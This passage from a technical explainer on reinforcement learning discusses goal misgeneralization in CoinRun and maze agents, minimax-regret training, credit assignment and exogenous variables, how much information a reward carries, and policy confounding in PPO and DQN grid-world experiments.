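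Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy for which the coin was invisible, and their agents missed the coin slightly less often than that policy did. But in a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin attracted these agents only weakly, if at all.

The agents in the original experiment had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted future reward to help train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted the most reward at the end of a level, and that adding or removing a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's prediction was typically highest just before the wall, but in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned something like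 "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", although both had trained on the same levels and rewards.

### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of levels were like this (about 2,000 in a set of 100,000), and larger shares reduced it further.

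Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. They used a different learning algorithm, ten random seeds and up to 500,000 parameter updates, with almost 100 million levels available for training. Agents trained with the coin always at the end still ignored it when it was elsewhere, even with a thousand times as many levels to draw on. But when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere.

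The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the rightmost 20% contained three possible positions. About two thirds of the levels therefore had the coin away from the end, but never far from it. Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin away from the end in only a few levels, but over a wide range of positions. Both approaches worked in CoinRun.

A narrow range didn't work as well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, possibly because an agent loses little time by going to the corner first if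 the cheese is always nearby.

Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In a grid-world game by Shah and colleagues, agents gain one point for eating an apple and lose one point when a monster catches them. Shields are worth no points, but each can destroy one monster. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always around, so shields are nearly always useful. Shah and colleagues trained agents on these short episodes for at least three billion steps, by which time performance had stopped improving. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

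The short episodes contained some evidence about the correct goal, since the agents got points for apples and never for shields. But always preferring shields to apples lost them so few points in 25 steps that training didn't correct this preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

### When the wrong goal is good enough

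Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare disagreeing levels can be before the wrong goal becomes acceptable in training. They write α for the share of disagreeing levels in training, which is 1 − q in the earlier notation. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less, and they scale it to lie between 0 and 1.

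Training rarely finds the very best policy. Suppose it stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem states that if

α ≤ ε,

at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the wrong goal wherever the two goals diverge.

In the proof, this policy and the best one earn the same return on agreeing levels. On disagreeing levels, the best policy earns at most 1 and this policy at least 0, so the difference is at most 1. Averaged over all training levels, the difference is at most α, which is no more than ε. After deployment, disagreeing levels may be much more common. If they make up a share β of all levels and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss is more than βC.

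For example, suppose that 0.1% of levels are disagreeing and the agent trains for 10,000 episodes. Only about ten of these episodes contain information about which goal is right. A policy that earns 1 on every agreeing level and 0 on every disagreeing level has an average return of 0.999. With ε = 1%, this is easily good enough. But if every level is disagreeing after deployment, the policy's average return is zero.

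The ten informative episodes are also hard to notice in the average success rate. If the agent fails 5% of levels for unrelated reasons, the average over 10,000 episodes typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, while pursuing the wrong goal lowers it by about 0.1 points.

Training for 100,000 episodes would raise the number of informative episodes to about 100, but pursuing the wrong goal would still lower the average return by only 0.1%. By the theorem's reasoning, longer training helps only if it shrinks ε by bringing the policy closer to the best possible return. In this example, ε would have to fall below 0.1%.

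The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and trained agents by domain randomization, drawing each level at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of disagreeing levels from 0.001% to 10% and trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the game with keys. The table shows roughly what share was enough to prevent most goal misgeneralization, with the earlier CoinRun result for comparison.

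| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share that was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| CoinRun | collect the coin | reach the end of the level | 2%, the smallest share tried |

With smaller shares of disagreeing levels in training, the agents still did well on agreeing levels. In the two cheese games, they often reached the corner or the dish on disagreeing levels, so they could navigate. In Keys and Chests, the training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, and the disagreeing levels had ten keys and three chests. Agents that had learned to value keys kept collecting them after they had more than they could use.

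The required share of disagreeing levels depends partly on how the game presents the two features. In Cheese on a Dish, the input marked the dish's position in six layers, like the six copies of the lamp, and the cheese's position in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one layer for each, domain randomization was fairly robust even with small shares of disagreeing levels. Adding layers for the dish made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

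They also tested longer training in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of the levels were disagreeing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, further training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, the agents were less reliable than most of those trained for 200 million steps by the methods described below.

### An adversary that picks the levels

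Domain randomization shows the agent disagreeing levels only as often as they occur in the fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary, a second part of the training system, choose the levels on which the agent does worst compared with what is possible. The measure is regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return on it.

The adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest expected regret, and the agent learns to make that maximum as small as possible. This objective is called minimax expected regret.

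In the example where 0.1% of levels are disagreeing levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal has a regret of 1 on those levels and 0 on all others, so its average regret in ordinary training is 0.001. An adversary would choose only disagreeing levels, which would raise the average to 1, a hundred times the 1% tolerance.

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the best possible value of this objective also has an average return within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of the available levels. Because the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so its maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε for every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. This argument doesn't depend on the share of disagreeing levels in training. If the agent sees only part of the level, a slightly weaker version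 holds.

An adversary that chooses levels by lowest return, rather than highest regret, can choose unsolvable mazes, where walls cut off the cheese and every policy gets zero. For most training mixes in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels that such an adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary agreeing levels. Agents trained this way did badly even on agreeing levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because the best possible return there is also zero, so an adversary that measures regret correctly has no reason to choose one.

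In practice, training can only approximate the ideal adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the highest-regret ones in a store of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on levels from this store. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the starting position. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn an agreeing level into a disagreeing one, but they could produce many variants of a disagreeing level once the store contained one.

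Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The practical estimate was the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on that level so far. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact value, calculated with an algorithm designed for each game.

In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked with 1% disagreeing levels under either estimate, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact value did best, resisting goal misgeneralization in all three games with every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. For the same number of training steps, the adversarial methods took about twice as long as domain randomization because they had to play additional levels to estimate regret.

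Level replay can keep a disagreeing level only after the ordinary distribution has produced one, so it became less effective as these levels became rarer. The main version of ACCEL failed for the same reason when that distribution produced none. Versions of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests generated disagreeing levels themselves, and worked even without any to start from.

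In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. If three chests are within reach but the agent has never opened more than one, the estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so regret appears to be zero even though the agent is missing two chests. Chests are rare on disagreeing levels, and an agent seldom opens them all by chance, so the adversary failed to identify the levels the agent most needed. Level replay suffered less from this error, possibly because it had less freedom to act on wrong estimates.

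Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 different positions in a single maze and found that even agents that did well on average did poorly at some positions.

### What the remedy takes for granted

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent on disagreeing levels once they find them, for instance in a simulator. The developers don't need to know the wrong goal in advance, but the range of possible levels has to include situations where pursuing that goal fails, which is hard to ensure for a system used outside a game.

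Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the user always met friends in restaurants, the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way the user prefers. To prevent this, its developers would have had to include something like a pandemic in its training. Many other conditions also stay constant during training, and it is hard to predict which of them will change.

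The remedy also requires the reward to be correct on disagreeing levels. In a maze, the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, wherever the cheese is. In other tasks, designers may have written the reward with ordinary cases in mind. If the reward is wrong in the unusual cases that the adversary selects, the agent will get more training on the wrong reward.

If situations where the features disagree are available but their rewards aren't, a person may be able to supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin placed at random, without any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and going right. A human could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in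 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without any human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary and the experiment covers only one game, but it suggests that very little extra information may be enough once a system has identified the candidate goals.

An agent can't learn which goal is right before deployment if its training includes no disagreeing cases. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever the models give different answers. In the lever task, a model that follows the switch and one that follows the lamp would differ the first time the lamp was wrong. This works only if the system has kept both models, and a system that acts only when all its models agree may ask for help too often to be useful.

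## Why learning from reward takes more trials

Even when training includes the cases that separate a core feature from a spurious one, an agent that learns from reward learns less from each case than a model that learns from labels, because it sees only the reward for the action it chose. With two levers, it sees half of the rewards on each trial, and with 100 levers it would see one in a hundred.

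The reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it. Because the reward is only a number, it doesn't show which action that was or which part of the observation made it a good one. Working this out is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky discussed in 1961. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) point out in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* that events outside the agent's control make this problem worse, because the agent has to separate the effect of its own action from everything else that changed the reward.

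### One coin strengthens every active feature

REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient algorithm, a kind of algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters directly by gradient steps. After an episode with total reward R, it changes the parameters by

η × R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t after observation oₜ, ∇ is the gradient, and η is the learning rate. Each term of the sum points in the direction that makes one of the agent's actions more probable, and R determines how far the parameters move. The formula does not depend on whether a particular action contributed to the reward.

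Suppose the policy in the original lever task, where the lamp is irrelevant, has two weights. A positive side weight makes the agent more likely to pull right in every trial. A positive lamp weight makes it more likely to pull right when the lamp is on and less likely when it is off. Both weights start at zero, so at first the agent pulls each lever half the time.

If the agent pulls right while the lamp is on and gets a coin, both weights rise by 0.5η. Their effects add up when the lamp is on and cancel exactly when it is off, so after one coin the agent favours the right lever only when the lamp is on. If 50 other features had been active, all their weights would have risen too.

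More episodes correct this. A coin for pulling right with the lamp off raises the side weight but lowers the lamp weight, and since the lamp lights at random, the changes to its weight cancel on average. Suppose the right lever pays with probability 0.6 and the left one with probability 0.4. The side weight then rises by an average of 0.05η per episode, while the lamp weight is typically about 0.35η√t from zero after t episodes. The two are equal after about 50 episodes, and after 5,000 the side weight is typically ten times as large. With 1,000 irrelevant cues instead of one lamp, the earlier drift-against-noise formula gives about 690 episodes before the side weight exceeds the largest irrelevant weight. These figures assume a learning rate low enough that the agent keeps pulling both levers about equally often.

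Subtracting the average reward, here 0.5, reduces the noise. A missing coin then counts as −0.5, so it also changes the weights. The average push on the side weight stays the same, but the random pushes shrink from about 0.35η to 0.25η, which cuts the number of episodes needed from 50 to 25.

Delaying the reward has a larger effect. Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls, with the lamp changing at random between them. If each coin arrives immediately and the agent credits it only to the pull that earned it, 25 pulls are still enough. If all the coins arrive at the end, REINFORCE multiplies all ten gradients by the same total. An episode's average push on the side weight is ten times as large as a single pull's, but so is the noise, because the luck of all ten pulls affects every gradient. The agent therefore needs 25 episodes, or 250 pulls. In this task, paying only at the end of an episode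 of T pulls multiplies the number of pulls needed by T.

In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) studied agents that see only an episode's total loss, in settings where the losses themselves can change between episodes. For agents that already know how their actions change the state, the lowest achievable shortfall over K episodes grows as H²√(SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the episode length therefore quadruples the shortfall, although it only doubles the most an agent can lose in an episode.

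### The lamp after 20 episodes

An agent can also keep a separate average for each combination of lamp and lever. If it spreads 20 episodes evenly over the four combinations, it has five trials of each. The standard error of the difference between the two levers, under a given state of the lamp, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/5 + 0.4 × 0.6/5) ≈ 0.31.

The true difference between the levers is only 0.2. The left lever, which is the worse one, has produced a reward more often than the right one in 17% of cases, and the two are tied in another 20%. If the agent breaks ties at random, it therefore prefers the worse lever about a quarter of the time. There is also a 39% chance that it prefers one lever when the lamp is on and the other when it is off, even though the lamp is irrelevant.

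After 2,000 episodes, each combination has 500 trials, and the standard error is about 0.03. The chance that the left lever looks better is then less than one in a billion. The agent needs about 65 trials of each combination to reduce the chance of a mistake under a given lamp state to 1%.

Each additional on-off cue doubles the number of combinations if the agent keeps them all separate:

| Irrelevant cues | Combinations of cues and lever | Episodes for 65 trials of each |
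|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 130 |
| 1 | 4 | 260 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,160 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 133,120 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | about 136 million |

In the impostor count, by contrast, the number of examples needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of features. That count assumed a learner that tests each simple rule on all the data. The agent in the table never combines trials with different cues, so it has to learn repeatedly that the right lever is better.

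The numbers in the table also depend on the agent trying everything equally often. Suppose that with the lamp on, the right lever has given a reward once in five pulls and the left lever twice. The right lever gives one reward or none in five pulls about 9% of the time. An agent that always chooses the lever with the higher average will now pull left whenever the lamp is on. The left lever's average will settle near 0.4, but the right lever's will stay at 0.2 because the agent isn't collecting more data on it. The agent has roughly a 90% chance of never pulling the right lever again with the lamp on, even over millions of episodes.

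The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing actions that don't look best. If the agent picks a lever at random on 10% of trials, it will pull right about 50 more times in the next 1,000 trials with the lamp on. That would probably raise the right lever's average above 0.5 and correct the mistake. But the agent keeps pulling the worse lever occasionally, and its data become just as lopsided once it has settled on the better one.

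### Rewards that no action earned

An exogenous variable is a part of the agent's surroundings that changes over time without responding to the agent's actions or affecting its reward. The lamp in the original task is an example. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) uses the term more broadly, to include things that affect the reward but that the agent can't control.

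Suppose that a passer-by drops two coins into the tray on half of the trials, whichever lever the agent pulls. The variance of a lever's own payoff is 0.24, and the passer-by adds 1, for a total of 1.24. Dietterich and colleagues use a standard inequality to show how this affects learning. To estimate the average return of a fixed policy to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to run

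N ≥ variance of the return/(δε²)

trials. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is 480 trials without the passer-by and 2,480 with him. If the agent can see when he adds coins, it can subtract them and go back to 480. They proved that if the reward is the sum of an uncontrolled part and a part that the agent can influence, any policy that is optimal for the second part alone is optimal for the whole.

Their algorithms use recorded data to identify what is uncontrolled. They search for combinations of variables whose next values depend on their own current values, but not on the action or the remaining variables. A linear regression then predicts the reward from those combinations, and the agent trains on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction.

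One test used a simulator of a mobile phone network, built from five days of hourly data from 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band, and it lost reward for every percentage point of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. Agents trained on the corrected reward converged in 165 steps. An ordinary agent had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

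Removing the uncontrolled part of the reward doesn't always help. If the passer-by instead added a single coin almost only when the lever failed to pay, the total would vary less than the lever's payoff alone, so subtracting his coins would add noise. Removal helps only if the variance of the uncontrolled return is greater than −2 times its covariance with the rest of the return. Dietterich and colleagues built an artificial task that violates this condition, and an agent given the true decomposition learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. Agents that used estimated decompositions kept up with the full-reward agent because the estimation algorithms found additional uncontrolled variation that the researchers hadn't known about.

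### Finding three relevant lamps among 20

An agent still has to distinguish just as many states after noise is subtracted from its reward. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem in a setting where the state consists of d variables, each with S possible values. At most k of these variables are endogenous, and together they include everything the agent can change and everything that affects its reward. The others are exogenous and may follow complicated patterns over time, like the flight paths of birds over a forest trail while someone walks along it.

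Suppose a panel has 20 lamps, of which only three respond to the agent's levers and determine its reward, so that S = 2, d = 20 and k = 3. The panel has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, but the three relevant lamps have only 2³ = 8. An agent that learns about each state separately needs a number of episodes polynomial in Sᵈ, while an agent told in advance which lamps are relevant would need a number polynomial in Sᵏ. ExoRL, Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, isn't given this information, but it needs a number polynomial only in Sᵏ and log d.

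With 40 lamps, the panel would have about 1.1 trillion states, a million times as many as before, but log d would rise only from 3.0 to 3.7. A simpler approach would be to train a separate agent on each of the 1,140 sets of three lamps in the 20-lamp panel and keep the best. The number of episodes this takes is polynomial in Sᵏ and dᵏ, so it still grows quickly as the panel gets larger.

Efroni and colleagues describe three difficulties that make feature selection harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning:

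- **Identification.** If a lever changes a lamp's chance of lighting by only a tiny amount, showing whether the lamp responds at all could take an enormous number of episodes.
- **Exploration.** A lever may affect a lamp only in a situation that takes several well-chosen actions to reach. An agent that tests all the lamps first and explores afterwards will miss this, but to explore efficiently it already needs to know which lamps are relevant.
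- **Entanglement.** If the agent chooses levers according to an exogenous lamp, the lamps it controls start to vary with that lamp. Data collected in this way can no longer be analysed as if the two kinds of lamp were independent.

ExoRL deals with these difficulties by building a policy cover for each time step. A policy cover is a small set of policies that each reach a particular combination of the endogenous variables with nearly the highest possible probability. In the example, a cover contains at most eight policies.

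For every set of up to three lamps, the algorithm looks for the policies most likely to produce each on-off pattern. It then searches for the smallest set of lamps whose policies can also produce all the other patterns as reliably as possible. This set can't contain an exogenous lamp. The best policy that ignores exogenous lamps produces any given pattern at least as reliably as a policy that takes account of them, so dropping an exogenous lamp would give a smaller set that works equally well. With a limited number of episodes, the algorithm can only estimate how likely each policy is to produce a pattern, so it penalizes each lamp in the set to keep estimation errors from adding exogenous ones.

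ExoRL doesn't have to classify every lamp correctly, because the chosen set may omit some endogenous lamps as long as the agent can explore without them. It selects lamps and explores at the same time, using the covers for earlier steps to reach new situations. Its policies don't cause entanglement because they ignore exogenous lamps. Once it has covers for every step, it uses them to collect data on rewards, then works backwards from the last step to find the best actions.

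The full bound on the number of episodes, leaving out a constant, is

A S³ᵏ H² (Sᵏ + H²) k³ log(dSAH/δ) × (1/ε² + 1/η²),

where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, δ is the probability of failure and η is a measure of how easy the endogenous states are to reach. For the panel with two levers, ten steps, ε = η = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 580 billion. Doubling the number of lamps would add only 7%. The theorem is therefore informative about how the requirement grows, but says little about how many episodes a real panel would take. For as few as 20 lamps, the guarantee for an agent that treats every state separately may be no worse.

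The guarantee also assumes that each variable has a finite number of values and that the exogenous variables evolve independently of the endogenous ones from the start. Any endogenous state that is reachable at a given step must be reachable with a probability of at least η. The algorithm needs an upper limit on k and a lower limit on η. Its computing time still grows as dᵏ, because it checks every set of up to k variables.

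### Complicated features that don't matter

An irrelevant feature can be much harder to predict than the relevant ones. In *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, Guo and Brunskill (2017) give the example of making tea next to a window. Predicting the sky may require the date, time and weather, but a water temperature sensor may be enough for the tea.

Guo and Brunskill studied factored decision processes, in which each feature's next value depends on the action and on a limited set of features called its parents. The in-degree is the largest number of parents any feature has. Learning how a feature behaves requires data on every combination of its parents' values, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the in-degree. They proved that an agent can learn with an amount of data that grows exponentially only with the in-degree of the necessary features, even without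 being told which features those are.

Their algorithm first assumes that every feature has just one parent. It tries to reach particular combinations of feature values, and if it repeatedly fails to reach one, it concludes that some of its assumed parent sets are wrong. To find them, it compares each set's predictions with those of sets twice as large. It temporarily ignores features it can't model, acts on the rest, then repeats the process with a higher number of parents. Once this number reaches the in-degree of the necessary features, the agent performs almost optimally. If the features are on-off, raising the in-degree from three to ten increases the size of the larger sets from six features to 20, and the number of combinations of values in each from 64 to more than a million.

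The algorithm can't permanently discard features early because it may not have seen them vary. In one example, a feature that is almost always off changes how other features behave when it comes on. Until the data include cases where it is on, no analysis can show whether it matters. Guo and Brunskill therefore assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average, and that doubling the size of a wrong parent set is enough to expose the error.

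### Uncontrolled features that do matter

In the lever task with the switch, the agent can't move the switch, but the switch determines which lever gives a reward. The definition used by Efroni and colleagues counts anything that affects the reward as endogenous, so it correctly includes the switch. A method that keeps only the features an agent can control would discard the switch.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) develops a method of that kind for simulated robots. The robots receive up to 100 extra sensor readings as distractions, some of which imitate real readings or drift with progress through the episode. The method runs 80 trials with a simple probing policy and 80 with completely random actions, each 200 steps long. It keeps only the readings whose changes differ between the two sets of trials by more than chance would explain. Choosing actions at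 random breaks any link between the actions and outside causes, so a reading that only shares a cause with the agent's usual behaviour fails the test.

The table shows the average return over five runs with a standard learning algorithm:

| Simulated task | All readings, easy | All readings, medium | All readings, hard | Filtered readings, hard | True readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 857 | 902 | 414 | 842 | 785 |
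| Cheetah | 508 | 113 | 63 | 436 | 472 |
| Reacher | 748 | 12 | 8 | 907 | 925 |

The unfiltered agent coped with the medium level of distraction in the walker task but failed almost completely in the reacher task, so the number of distracting readings alone doesn't predict how much they hurt performance. Selecting readings by their statistical association with actions did even worse than using all of them in most of these cases. The test with random actions takes 32,000 steps and is only possible where random actions are safe. It works here because the added readings have no effect on the reward.

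Maran and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which uncontrolled variables such as share prices, rainfall and traffic do matter. An agent doesn't have to explore to learn about these variables, since they change in the same way whatever it does. If it already knows how its own actions work, it can use one observed sequence of prices to calculate what every other trading decision would have earned. The bound on its total shortfall then grows with the square root of the number of uncontrolled states and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't depend on the number of actions or controllable states. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the square-root growth.

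In a grid world where a taxi had to work around random traffic jams, an agent of this type learned the best policy within the first few episodes, while a standard method needed thousands. However, unlike the standard method, the agent was given the rules for how the taxi moved at the start. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* uses a similar division for inventory control, where customer demand is the only source of randomness.

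Camera images are harder to handle because relevant and exogenous variables affect the same pixels. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) addresses this by learning an encoder, a function that extracts only the controllable state from an observation. The method assumes that each action has a completely predictable effect on the controllable state, which ExoRL doesn't require. Practical tests use much richer distractions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains simulated robots for 500,000 steps while the background video, camera and colours change, then evaluates them with different videos. The agents see many frames during training, but only four background videos.

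### At most one bit per episode

Rewards and labels can also be compared by how many bits of information they carry. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reward that is either 0 or 1 therefore carries at most one bit on average, however long the episode. It carries less if success is rare or almost certain. At a success rate of 1% it carries about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01 bits.

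*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this argument to language models. In supervised learning, every token of an answer provides information, so an episode with thousands of tokens can supply thousands of bits. A policy gradient algorithm gets roughly one bit from the same episode. In one experiment, a model tried about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt.

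Thinking Machines tested what this implies for training by freezing the original model and training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Their smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, almost ten for every available bit, and it learned as well as the full model, which has about 8 billion. *TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, reports 91% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems after training only 13 parameters. Both results are consistent with rewards supplying little information, but they could also mean that models already trained on large amounts of text need only a small change to do well on such problems.

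*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, argues that counting bits underestimates how well models can learn from reward. Most of the many bits from predicting every token are irrelevant to whether an answer succeeds, while the few bits from reward all concern success. On this view, reward works well for pretrained models because they are already close to the desired behaviour. An agent that starts from nothing has to learn both to see and to act from those few bits, which would explain why older game-playing agents needed so much practice.

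The lever task suggests that the post is too optimistic about noisy rewards. Suppose the agent knows that one lever pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but not which is which. The outcome of a pull carries a full bit, since a coin and no coin are equally likely from the agent's point of view. Yet only

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03

bits of it concern which lever is better, and the rest is luck. A label naming the better lever would supply the whole bit at once, but the agent needs at least 35 pulls to collect as much. The post does acknowledge in a footnote that the signal from rewards can vary a great deal.

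The one-bit limit applies only to the reward, not to the agent's other observations. ExoRL builds its policy covers without rewards, by observing which lamps respond to its actions. Identifying three lamps out of 20 takes just over ten bits, so an agent that learned only from a binary reward would need at least 11 episodes, even if every reward provided a full bit. A single observation of the panel shows all 20 lamps and can carry up to 20 bits. REINFORCE doesn't use this information directly, because its formula includes observations only as inputs to the policy and doesn't reward the agent for predicting what happens next.

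## How an agent's own behaviour creates false correlations

In supervised learning, the dataset fixes the agreement rate between a core feature and a spurious one. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so its behaviour affects the agreement rate. In the lamp task, an unlucky agent could stop pulling the better lever and never discover its mistake. A related problem can arise after an agent has learned a task perfectly. Once it always behaves the same way, a feature that it needs in general may become redundant on the path it takes, and with further training the agent may stop using it.

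Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. The two features are correlated only because the agent keeps following one policy, whereas in the examples of goal misgeneralization, the designers had put the coin at the end of every training level.

### The Frozen T-Maze

In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent starts at the left end of a small maze and sees a green or purple signal. The right end has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and loses 1 for reaching the other. It also loses 0.1 per step, so shorter routes are better. The agent can always see its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

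An agent that wanders at random could be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so its location doesn't reveal which goal is correct. The best policy is to go up at the start if the signal is green, down if it is purple, and then straight to the goal. These two paths don't overlap, so an agent that follows this policy and is on the upper path must have seen a green signal. From the second step onwards, it can choose the correct goal by location alone.

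In the terms used for the switch and the lamp, the signal is the core feature and the path is the spurious one. Their agreement rate is around 0.5 while the agent moves at random, but it rises to 1 as the agent settles on the best policy. Once it reaches 1, the new data contains no cases where the two features disagree.

To test whether agents still use the signal, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembers the signal can walk back, but one that relies on its location heads for the wrong goal. The agent could have reached the same positions in the original maze by choosing different actions, so the test doesn't require it to cope with unfamiliar places or new rewards. The researchers call this out-of-trajectory generalization.

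Another example is an office robot that fetches coffee from one room and photocopies from another. One day the usual corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room. In training it had only gone there to make copies, so it comes back with copies instead of coffee.

### The definition

Suppose an agent uses only some of the information available to it, and write Φ(s) for the part it uses in situation s. In the maze, Φ(s) might be just the location. A policy π confounds this choice of information if, for some situation and some action a,

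R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of what happens next.

The left side is the reward for action a when the agent has reached Φ(s) by following its policy. The right side uses the do-operator from causal inference, which means that the features in Φ(s) are set to these values directly, and every history compatible with them counts, including ones the policy would never produce.

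An agent following the best policy always gets a reward of 1 at the green goal, because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal instead, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. The reward can differ between these two cases, so the policy confounds the relationship between location and reward.

Suau and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a policy allows an agent to predict rewards and next situations from fewer variables than it would need in general. A policy can also make an irrelevant variable look sufficient. In another example of theirs, an agent walks through a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal and can see how many steps have passed. If it always takes the same route, the step count reveals its location, so it could choose every action from the count alone. But if anything delays the agent, the count no longer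 matches its location and becomes useless for choosing actions.

A neural network may ignore variables that seem unnecessary because it treats similar situations alike, but an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every history can't drop a variable in this way.

### PPO and DQN in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (deep Q-network). PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data collected with its current policy. DQN is off-policy, so it can also learn from data collected with earlier policies. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and updates on random samples of them. When the buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one.

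They trained agents in three small grid worlds, with ten random seeds for each, and regularly tested them in altered versions.

| World | What the agent needs in general | What is enough on its usual path | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | signal and location | location | ice moves it to the other path |
| Key2Door | location and whether it has the key | location | it starts near the door without the key |
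| Diversion | row and column | column | a sign forces it into the other row |

In Diversion, the agent sees both its row and its column at every step, so policy confounding doesn't require hidden information.

PPO's return in the altered worlds rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to a particular path. An agent from the middle of training would therefore have done better in the test than the final one. DQN still performed optimally in both versions of all three worlds long after it had found the best policy.

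PPO agents in the T-Maze learned to use the signal near the goals and then lost that ability. The researchers tested this by swapping green for purple in the agent's remembered observations and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right of the maze, close to the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period, the signal became increasingly important at the starting position.

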